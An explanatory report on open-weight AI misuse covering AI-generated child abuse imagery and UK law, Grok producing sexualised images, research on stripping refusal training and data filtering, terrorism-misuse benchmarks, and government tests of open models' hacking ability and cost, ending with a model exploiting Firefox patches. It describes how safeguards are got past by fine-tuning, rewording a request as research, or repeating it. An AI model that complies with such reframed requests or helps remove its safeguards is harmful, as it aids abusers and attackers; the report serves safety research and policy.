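Because no provider monitors the requests, abuse is detected only when an image or its maker is found some other way. Hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation's take reports from the public and search for material themselves. When they find a criminal image, they ask the company hosting it to remove it, which takes longer if the host is abroad, where the law may treat artificial images differently. Of 74 reports of AI-generated material between April and September 2024, 73 came from the ordinary web, and Russia and the United States hosted the most sites, according to the foundation's *Public exposure to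 ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases*.

Children can report pictures of themselves through a British service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software.

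After analysts confirm that an image is criminal, they turn it into a hash, a short code that identifies it. Technology companies compare uploads with a list of these codes and can block a known picture without anyone looking at it again. This works well against photographs that circulate for years. But a newly generated picture has no code on the list, and an offender can make hundreds more while an analyst assesses a handful. Companies can also use classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse, but these make mistakes, so people still have to check the results.

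AI images also take up police time, because officers may search for a child who does not exist. They may also overlook a real child. The Internet Watch Foundation describes the first known case of an offender passing off real abuse images as AI-generated. Investigators discovered that the images were real by checking them against Britain's national database of abuse images.

Offenders who work in private are often discovered when they share material. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. Investigators learned of him because Instagram had reported his account for distributing some of the images. In February 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced 25 arrests in an operation that began with a Danish man who sold access to AI-generated abuse images on his website. Police found his customers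 through the site.

A seized computer can supply much of the evidence that a provider's logs would have held, including the images and the model. But the police need a reason to seize it, and they may never have one if the offender shares nothing, pays nobody and attracts no attention in other ways.

Governments have responded by requiring more monitoring where images are shared. New British regulations require certain online platforms to report abuse material to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. Under rules announced in DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), platforms must also remove users as soon as they share such material. Both measures can catch people who make the images at home and share them, but neither applies to making the images.

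### Laws against the tools

In 2023 British law covered the images, but a person could legally possess a model altered to produce them. The foundation was unsure whether it or the police could require a website to remove such a model. It also saw practical difficulties with a ban, because having a model might amount only to preparing for a crime, and prosecutors would need to show what the model was for.

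The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* introduces an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply "a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence covers both downloaded models and websites. The maximum sentence is five years. A person has a defence if they did not know what they had and had no reason to suspect it.

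An internet company that unknowingly hosts such a model commits no offence if it removes the model promptly after finding out. This gives model libraries a strong reason to act on complaints. The offence applies to tools made or adapted for abuse, so it does not appear to cover publishing a general-purpose generator such as Stable Diffusion, even though offenders can adapt one.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only certain provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for police forces. On 28 July the official text still marked the image-generator offence as prospective, meaning not yet in force. Prosecutors cannot use the offence until ministers set a starting date. Press coverage in October, including *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), nonetheless described adapting or distributing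 these models as already illegal.

Once it applies, the police will be able to charge somebody over the model alone, without proving that the person made any particular image with it. They will still have to find the model first. The Act may help with this by letting border officers require travellers whom they reasonably suspect of carrying abuse images to unlock their devices, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

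The United States and the European Union have moved more slowly. As of March 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation had found no US federal law that explicitly banned the generators. US prosecutors can use child abuse laws if an image shows a real child and obscenity laws if it is wholly artificial. But in the Wisconsin case a judge held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of artificial images, though not their production. The European Union was negotiating a ban on models designed for abuse, and in October the foundation was still pressing it to act.

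### Abuse images from hosted services

Closed models have caused the same harm when their providers allowed it. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's hosted AI system, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of Grok's output and estimated that it had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

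That is several times the number of AI images that the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed in all of 2025. The comparison is rough because the campaign group extrapolated from a sample and counted sexualised pictures, many of which would not meet the legal definition of abuse material. It still shows that a closed model with weak safeguards can spread this harm faster than open-weight models, because millions of people already have the app and can use it without technical skill.

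xAI was at least able to change the service. In January 2026 it restricted image generation to paying users and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The British government also brought into force a ban on creating intimate images of people without their consent, which Parliament had passed the previous summer, as Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* recounts.

Smaller hosted services are harder to classify. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* describes companion sites, found in 2025, that offered explicit chats with simulated children and could generate criminal images alongside them. People reached the sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. An operator can build such a site on an open-weight model without asking the model's developer, so some of the harm from hosted services may also come from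 published weights. It is impossible to say how much, because the foundation's totals do not separate images by model.

"Nudify" services, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, take even less skill to use. In a Spanish case from 2023, twenty girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims, and investigators linked eleven boys to making or sharing the pictures. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging service Telegram spread thousands of fake sexual images connected with more than 200 schools and universities. More than 80% of those the police arrested were teenagers. An easy app probably matters more to offenders like these than the privacy of running a model at home, and shutting the app down can stop many of them.

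## Safeguards inside the weights: how cheaply they are removed and whether data filtering lasts

Someone who runs a model privately still faces the safeguards in its weights. Most developers rely on refusal training, but some have also tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data, as Stability AI did with pornography in 2022, so that there is less to uncover later.

### Why refusal training is fragile

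A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes afterwards and uses far less data. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until a refusal becomes the likely answer. This changes which answers the model gives but does not remove the chemistry or programming it learned in pretraining.

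Researchers who removed refusal training from various models in 2023 reported costs ranging from a few dollars to just under $200. A user who downloads a copy with the refusal training already removed pays nothing, and even $200 spread over 1,000 attempts at misuse adds only 20 cents to each.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. For each model, they looked for the changes that produced the most harmful answers while lowering its score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated each answer from 0 to 1 on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, and early tests on two larger models gave similar results. Even retraining on harmless material weakened the refusals, so a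 business that adapts a model to its own work may damage the safeguards by accident.

The limit on lost ability matters because a model that never refuses may still be useless. When the researchers removed the limit, one model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A stripped model's compliance rate is therefore a poor measure of how much it would help an attacker.

### A benchmark for terrorist misuse

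Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced a pilot benchmark that tests models with requests based on real terrorist activity. The London non-profit put single questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

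Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed the user's stated purpose from causing harm to doing research and kept the technical content the same. The espionage group that used Claude in 2025 exploited the same weakness by presenting its attack as security testing.

Two models stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Among the others, Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, China's MiniMax was close behind, and two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. The ranking did not depend mainly on whether a model was open or closed, and developers of open-weight models can evidently train refusals well if they choose to. But the ranking describes models as their developers released them, and anyone can download Falcon3 and strip its safeguards.

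The sample was small, with about 90 responses per model, or roughly one for each combination of 26 types of misuse and three stated purposes. Tech Against Terrorism's full list has 151 types of misuse. All the questions were text, in English and without follow-ups, so someone who rephrased a refused request might well have got further. Tech Against Terrorism therefore regards the results as a minimum. Nobody tested whether the answers would work in practice.

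DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) quotes outside experts who disagree about how much difference such answers make. Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that would-be attackers can find bomb-making instructions elsewhere online, and doubted that AI would make their attacks more successful. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, conceded that a determined person will eventually find most information, but argued that models make this faster and easier, and that having "a bomb-making coach" is quite different from finding a manual. The benchmark cannot settle this disagreement because the testers asked only single questions, and coaching takes a long conversation.

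### Training meant to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive hostile retraining. In one common approach, the developer simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes less progress. Researchers often measure resistance in retraining steps. In each step, the attacker runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once.

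Developers of methods for making safeguards harder to remove often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps or more. In independent tests, the best methods withstand only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute says that a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven tamper-resistant methods to three models, and none withstood a full-strength attack. One of the better methods, TAR, lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A version of a Llama model hardened by TAR's inventors did somewhat better, but scored only about 18% on a general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong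 format.

Some methods worked against a much weaker attack. After careful tuning, one of them cut the harmfulness score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. That could help against accidental damage or a half-hearted attempt, but it offers little protection against a skilled attacker.

### Deep Ignorance: filtering before training

If a model never learned a dangerous fact, an attacker who removes its refusals must still teach it that fact. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how hard this is by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without documents related to biological weapons.

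The filter had two stages. The first was a text search that checked every training document for technical terms, which an existing AI model had listed from 24,453 biology documents. This search cleared more than 90% of the training documents. The second was a small classifier that could select which of the remaining documents to remove. The researchers trained one model without the classifier, removing everything the search caught, which was about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. For another model, they added the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5% of documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

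The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions, to avoid handling real weapons knowledge. The questions are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version, with 1,076 questions, in which the model did not see the options and the researchers checked which answer it rated most likely.

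The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than models given a different safeguard after training. Filtering did not noticeably reduce common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge outside biology.

The filtered models' main advantage was their resistance to hostile retraining. They withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those other safeguards but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

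O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, which would cost about $100 at a rent of $3 an hour per card. They think the greater obstacle is finding suitable text. The WMDP documents and questions, which stand in for material about real weapons, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the real material would probably be harder to get. But nobody knows how good the text has to be, and only one attacker would have to pay for it.

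Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. In a test of 1,000 questions based on biology papers, the filtered models answered well when each question came with a summary of the relevant paper. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both supplied text and hostile retraining.

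How serious this is depends on who finds the text. A person who can already pick out the right paper probably needs less help from a model. But many AI systems can search the web themselves, although a model with no knowledge of a subject may be worse at searching for it, as human novices are. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

The researchers also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the models even harder to retrain. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess.

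All of this evidence comes from small, fairly weak models not trained to hold a conversation. Filtering also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion fit neither description well, because they can combine harmless concepts into an illegal image.

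### Does the effect last?

Later experiments have mostly used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested models of up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering seems to get more effective as models grow. They removed individual medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to reducing the computing power by a factor of about thirty.

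One worry about filtering is that a model may need to know about a danger to refuse requests about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, and the model trained without medical words refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one. The model trained with whole documents removed did much worse, and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

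Measuring which training tokens most influence a model may also lead to better filters. *Bergson* (2026) describes software for this and tests it on text used to retrain a Deep Ignorance model. Removing the most influential tenth of the tokens raised the model's error on biosecurity questions 21 times as much as removing a random tenth, although both effects were small.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, then used some of them once every 50 training steps to push the model's predictions of medical text in the wrong direction. They measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make the model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion weights, the attacker would need 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short book, after filtering alone, and 2.09 million tokens, or about twenty such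 books, when the suppression was added.

That is a large relative improvement, but twenty books is not a lot of text, and it is far less than the 300 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* tests. The figures are not directly comparable, because a small unfiltered model knows little medicine and so is easy to catch up with, and the style of medical papers is probably easier to learn to predict than the answers to exam questions. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models stayed behind the models that were only filtered throughout the attack. The advantage over filtering alone also grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model to twenty in the largest. Nobody yet knows whether it keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger.

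*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge to *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers retested the original models and found that an inexpensive change, which left a model's answers the same, could erase or reverse the filtered model's advantage. After the change and a short retraining, the filtered model got 69.3% of its training questions right, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once an attacker knows about such changes.

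Their evidence is narrower than that conclusion. They ran each test three times and stopped after 293 steps, far short of 10,000. On questions the models had not seen in retraining, the filtered model still scored lower (54% against 60%), though the gap had been about 15 points before the change. So the filtered model may have learned the training questions as fast as the other model without learning the subject as thoroughly. Still, the result shows that the number of steps a model withstands in one test is a poor guarantee against a different attack.

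Filtering is also hard to do well. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI found one version of it ineffective for gpt-oss. Web text comes in many languages, and filters miss some harmful text and remove some harmless text. A developer may discover only after an expensive training run that the filter missed something, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a political objection, which is that a government could use the same methods to keep historical events or unwelcome opinions out of a model. If the government filters a public dataset, it can also affect models whose developers use the data without knowing what is missing. A filter that resists retraining would make such censorship harder for users to undo. Publishing what a filter removes would make abuse easier to spot, but a detailed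 list of dangerous documents would also help an attacker find them.

### Can filtering work for computer security?

The UK AI Security Institute names hacking, along with biological threats, as a subject that developers could filter out of training data. Hacking looks much harder to filter. Dangerous biology takes up a small share of the training documents, and a model can write good software without it. But a model learns to hack largely by learning how programs work, which its customers want it to know. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the same conflict, since strong coding ability is useful for both legitimate work and attacks.

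A developer could remove published exploits and hacking guides from the training data. But a model that reads code well could still detect that a program fails to check the length of an input, and work out what happens when the input is too long. It could then run the program, read the error message and try again. Much of the missing information is in the target software itself, whereas in the biology test the researchers had to supply the right paper. Removing enough ordinary code to prevent this would ruin the model for programmers and defenders.

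Cybersecurity text for retraining is also plentiful. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a model for cybersecurity work, collected about 459,000 documents from trusted security sources, or some 700 million tokens. That is more than twice the amount of text O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks, and it was in addition to a much larger collection that included security text from the public web. An attacker who wanted to restore filtered cybersecurity knowledge would therefore have much less trouble finding material than someone working on biological weapons.

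Filtering might still help with specialised facts that ordinary programming does not teach, such as how a particular make of industrial equipment communicates. A user with the manual could put those facts in the prompt, but others would have to find them first. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. For now, a developer who publishes the weights of a strong coding model has no proven way to keep most of its hacking ability out of the released model.

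## What an attack attempt costs: the UK institute's comparison of July 2026

If developers cannot keep hacking ability out of a published coding model, it matters how good the best published models are at hacking and how much that ability costs to use. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking. It covers two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro (released in April) and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June).

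### Short tasks and a simulated network

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. It rates 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person who knows little about security and 8 as needing an expert with at least ten years' experience. The rest fall in between. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI picked these 70 from a set of 96 to compare the results with those of older models. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

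The longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about twenty machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and recorded the average number of steps completed. Nobody defends the simulated network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

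On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released about four months earlier, in February 2026. AISI found V4-Pro comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, places V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5, so it may have lagged by slightly more than five months.

GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro both did worse in the simulated network. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first eleven steps, then stalled and ended up about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that was not among the best at hacking. AISI's headline estimate, a lag of 4 to 7 months, is therefore the range for GLM-5.2 on the two tests. V4-Pro was further behind on the longer test. AISI had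 measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Small differences in reliability also add up over a long attack. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 99% of the time completes the attack in 72% of runs, while one that manages 97% completes it in only 38%. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and its paper *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was strongest on short, well-defined tasks, rather than on attacks with several stages or open-ended searches for flaws. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspects that open-weight models sometimes cope less well with unfamiliar problems than their test scores suggest.

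### What $850 buys

AISI also worked out what the tests would cost at the prices each developer advertises for its own service.

| | Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 million tokens | about $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| Complete runs for $850 | 10 | 18 | 714 |

If the attack includes a step that V4-Pro cannot do, all 714 runs will fail at that step or earlier. If Opus completed an attack in one run out of ten, its expected cost per success would be $850, and V4-Pro would match that by completing one run in 714. Ten test runs cannot distinguish that success rate from zero, because a model that succeeds once in 714 runs has a 99% chance of failing all ten. On a real network, hundreds of failed runs would also give the defenders hundreds of chances to notice the attack.

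AISI's prices per task are easier to interpret because they cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so the cost of an attempt is also the cost of a success. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro, a 45-fold difference. But tasks that a model never fails are probably among the easier ones, and the savings on harder tasks could be much smaller.

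V4-Pro's price is so low partly because most of the tokens in a long test run are text the model has already processed. After each action, an AI agent reads the result and goes back over everything so far before choosing the next action. Providers can store that earlier work, which is called caching, and charge much less for it. In May, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, 1.45 cents per million of cached input and $3.48 per million of output. AISI's figure of $1.19 for 100 million tokens averages 1.2 cents per million, less than even the May price of cached input, so DeepSeek must have cut its prices since May.

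The size of the saving also depends on the closed model used for comparison. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US government counterpart, compared V4-Pro with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose as an American model of similar ability and price. At May prices, V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. A closed developer can evidently sell a small model about as cheaply. The 45-fold saving comes from comparing V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, which was one of the most expensive ways to solve an easy task.

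All these prices are for hosted access. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the two open-weight models, and it warns that actual costs may differ from its estimates. The cost of running a model locally depends instead on hardware rental prices and on how fast the model runs.

### Running the models privately

GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, far too much for one graphics card, so people usually run the model on a server with eight data-centre chips. One byte per weight is half the usual precision, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used this version on rented chips and reproduced Z.ai's scores on two tests. A private user therefore probably loses little performance by using the one-byte version.

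Lambda, which rents out such servers, measured GLM-5.2's speed on eight NVIDIA B200 chips. It sent 32 requests at a time, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 2,048 of output, and the server generated 1,454 output tokens per second. At that rate, the server processes 20.9 million tokens of input and generates 5.2 million of output in an hour. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the hosted price as $1.40 per million tokens of new input and $4.40 per million of output, so the same work would cost $52 through a provider.

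Renting the server costs more than that at recent prices. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, or $76 for eight. At that price, local deployment costs about 45% more than hosted access even if the server is never idle. But GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* has listed a B200 for as little as $3.06 an hour, and at that price local deployment is cheaper once the server is busy about half the time.

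Lambda's test resembles ordinary chat. A hacking run involves much more cached text, which a private server can also reuse. *Running GLM-5.2 on MI355X*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports speeds on an AMD chip for coding agents, which work in a similar loop. The highest speed was 11,956 tokens per second per chip, with the weights stored at half a byte each. At that speed, eight chips could process 8.3 billion tokens a day, enough for 83 runs of the length AISI used.

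GPUTable's lowest price for this chip is $4.50 an hour, or $864 a day for eight. At $46 per hosted run, local deployment becomes cheaper at 19 runs a day, a little under a quarter of the server's capacity. If the chips cost twice as much, the threshold doubles to 38 runs. At full capacity and the lower rent, a run costs about $10. Since people can rent servers by the hour or day, an attacker needs that many runs on only one day to save money. But someone who wants three runs would pay $138 through a provider and perhaps several times as much for a day on a private server.

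V4-Pro is different because DeepSeek's own price is so low. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* reports that a B200 running an August version of the model for coding agents processed up to 43,743 tokens per second. At that speed, 100 million tokens would cost $6.05 at the November rent and $1.94 at the lowest listed rent, while DeepSeek charged $1.19. A user could match DeepSeek's price only by renting B200s for less than $1.87 an hour and keeping them running at full speed. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.2 · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a B200 costs $1.73 an hour for a very large company that owns its chips. The B300 is more expensive but faster. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives a top speed of 97,619 tokens per second, at which 100 million tokens would cost $3.09 at the November rent of $10.85 an hour, or $1.00 at $3.51, the lowest rent GPUTable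 lists. A renter can therefore undercut DeepSeek by at most about 19 cents a run, and only with a very low rent and a chip that is busy at least 85% of the time.

Full speed also requires many runs at once. Each time a chip produces a token, it has to read the model's weights from memory, but one read can serve all the requests it is handling. When SemiAnalysis set up a B200 to answer fewer requests faster, the chip processed only 4,054 tokens per second, which raises the cost of 100 million tokens at the November rent from $6 to $65. To reach full speed, a lone attacker would have to supply all the requests himself.

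Private use of GLM-5.2 saves money only at high volume, and private use of V4-Pro saves very little at best and costs extra at the November rents. That extra cost is small for someone working at large scale. On a B200 at full speed, a private V4-Pro run costs about $5 more than a hosted one, while replacing banned accounts added $20 per attempt in the earlier example. The private run still costs about one-fourteenth as much as an Opus run. For someone who wants only a few attempts, hosted access or a smaller model makes more sense, because eight B200s cost over $1,800 a day at the November rent. These estimates leave out the time and skill needed to set up the server, and the speeds come from coding rather than hacking, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

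### What the models refuse

Price and ability matter less to an attacker if the model refuses to help. The open-weight models rarely refused AISI's requests. V4-Pro sometimes declined a short task, usually one that involved reverse engineering, but AISI overcame this by repeating the request a few times.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows that the model's refusals depend heavily on how a request is worded. CAISI sent the model 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that involved building an exploit for a known flaw, without any sign of criminal intent, and it never refused. CAISI regards its results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because it did not remove the refusal training, as a private user could.

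SaferAI, a safety non-profit, got a similar result. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks SaferAI set, nor any of the biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not complete the test. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

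Closed models' safeguards complicate any estimate of how far open-weight models are behind. CAISI measured hacking ability using versions of the closed models without the classifiers and other external safeguards that ordinary customers face. An attacker who can use only the public version gets less help than the score suggests, and may prefer an open-weight model that is four months behind but does what he asks. However, the 2025 espionage campaign shows that a patient group can get a closed model to do a great deal of hacking, so refusals do not eliminate the closed models' lead.

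### Why estimates of the lag differ

Researchers usually express the lag as the time between the release of an open-weight model and the earlier release of a closed model with a similar score. CAISI estimates scores with a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

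A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that have not all taken the same tests. On this measure, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability, as AISI also found on its short tasks. In overall ability, it was similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released six months earlier.

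The research group Epoch AI combines many public tests into an index of general ability and has made a separate index for hacking. Its *Open-weight models* lists the group's estimates, which have ranged from three to seven months.

| Published | Source | Ability measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General, average of leading open models | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General, V4-Pro | 8 |
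| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General, average since January | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | almost 7 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General, GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The choice of tests probably explains most of the disagreement. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro looked about as good as closed models released two months earlier. On the tests CAISI had committed to in advance, some of which are not public, it lagged closed models by eight months. A developer may report the tests on which its model does well, and may have trained the model on problems very similar to those in public tests, but it can do neither with a test it has never seen.

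The October estimate does not show that the gap in hacking ability has widened since July. Epoch AI built its hacking index from about fifteen tests that mostly measure how well a model can construct exploits, and GLM-5.2 seems to be weak at this. On ExploitBench, where models write exploits for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos line. An index made up mostly of such tests would give a longer lag than AISI's mixture of short tasks, even if the gap had not changed.

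The number of tokens a model may use also affects its score. Lyptus Research, which also tests hacking ability, measures it by how long the tasks a model can handle would take a human, and estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. The Decoder reports that when Lyptus raised GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the model went from handling three-hour tasks to ones of more than ten hours. If a bigger budget helps open-weight models more or less than closed ones, the lag changes with the budget.

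A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month as V4-Pro, and on CAISI's scale its odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4-Pro's. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has measured when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched models from before those jumps, and AISI cautions that their short lag does not predict how soon an open-weight model will match the newer ones.

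AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similarly capable models without the safeguards. That time may get longer, since EconoTimes reported in November that US limits on access to advanced computing could delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, from that month until 2027.

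## Repeated search for exploits: the Firefox experiment of October 2026

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens and measured how far it got. A real attacker can choose how much to spend and keep running a model until an attack works. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test of this approach using GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, against the current versions of Firefox and Chrome. The model broke into Firefox repeatedly but never broke into Chrome.

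### The patch gap

A patch is a change to a program that repairs a flaw, and the patch gap is the time between a patch becoming public and reaching users. Silvanovich (2026), in *How to fix a bug in a fix*, explains why repairs take time. A software company has to confirm the flaw, write the patch and check that it breaks nothing else. Sometimes a partner, such as a mobile network, must approve the update. Users' devices then have to install it, and some need a restart before it takes effect.

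Anyone can read Firefox's source code, and its maker, Mozilla, adds security patches to that code before releasing them to users. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) says that Mozilla describes these patches as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. But an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong.

This used to be slow work for specialists. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. They also cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The Firefox patches they studied, from early 2026, were released a median of 19 days after publication, so most attackers working at the earlier pace would have been too late.

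### Six versions of Firefox

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 a copy of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version came out. They told the model to look for security patches that Mozilla had published but not yet released to users, then let it run without help for up to 48 hours. GLM-5.3 had to recognise the security patches among the other changes and decide which flaws to use.

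The goal was a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The visitor only had to load the page. A criminal could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone signed in to a website.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours, and the computing for each version cost about $1,000.

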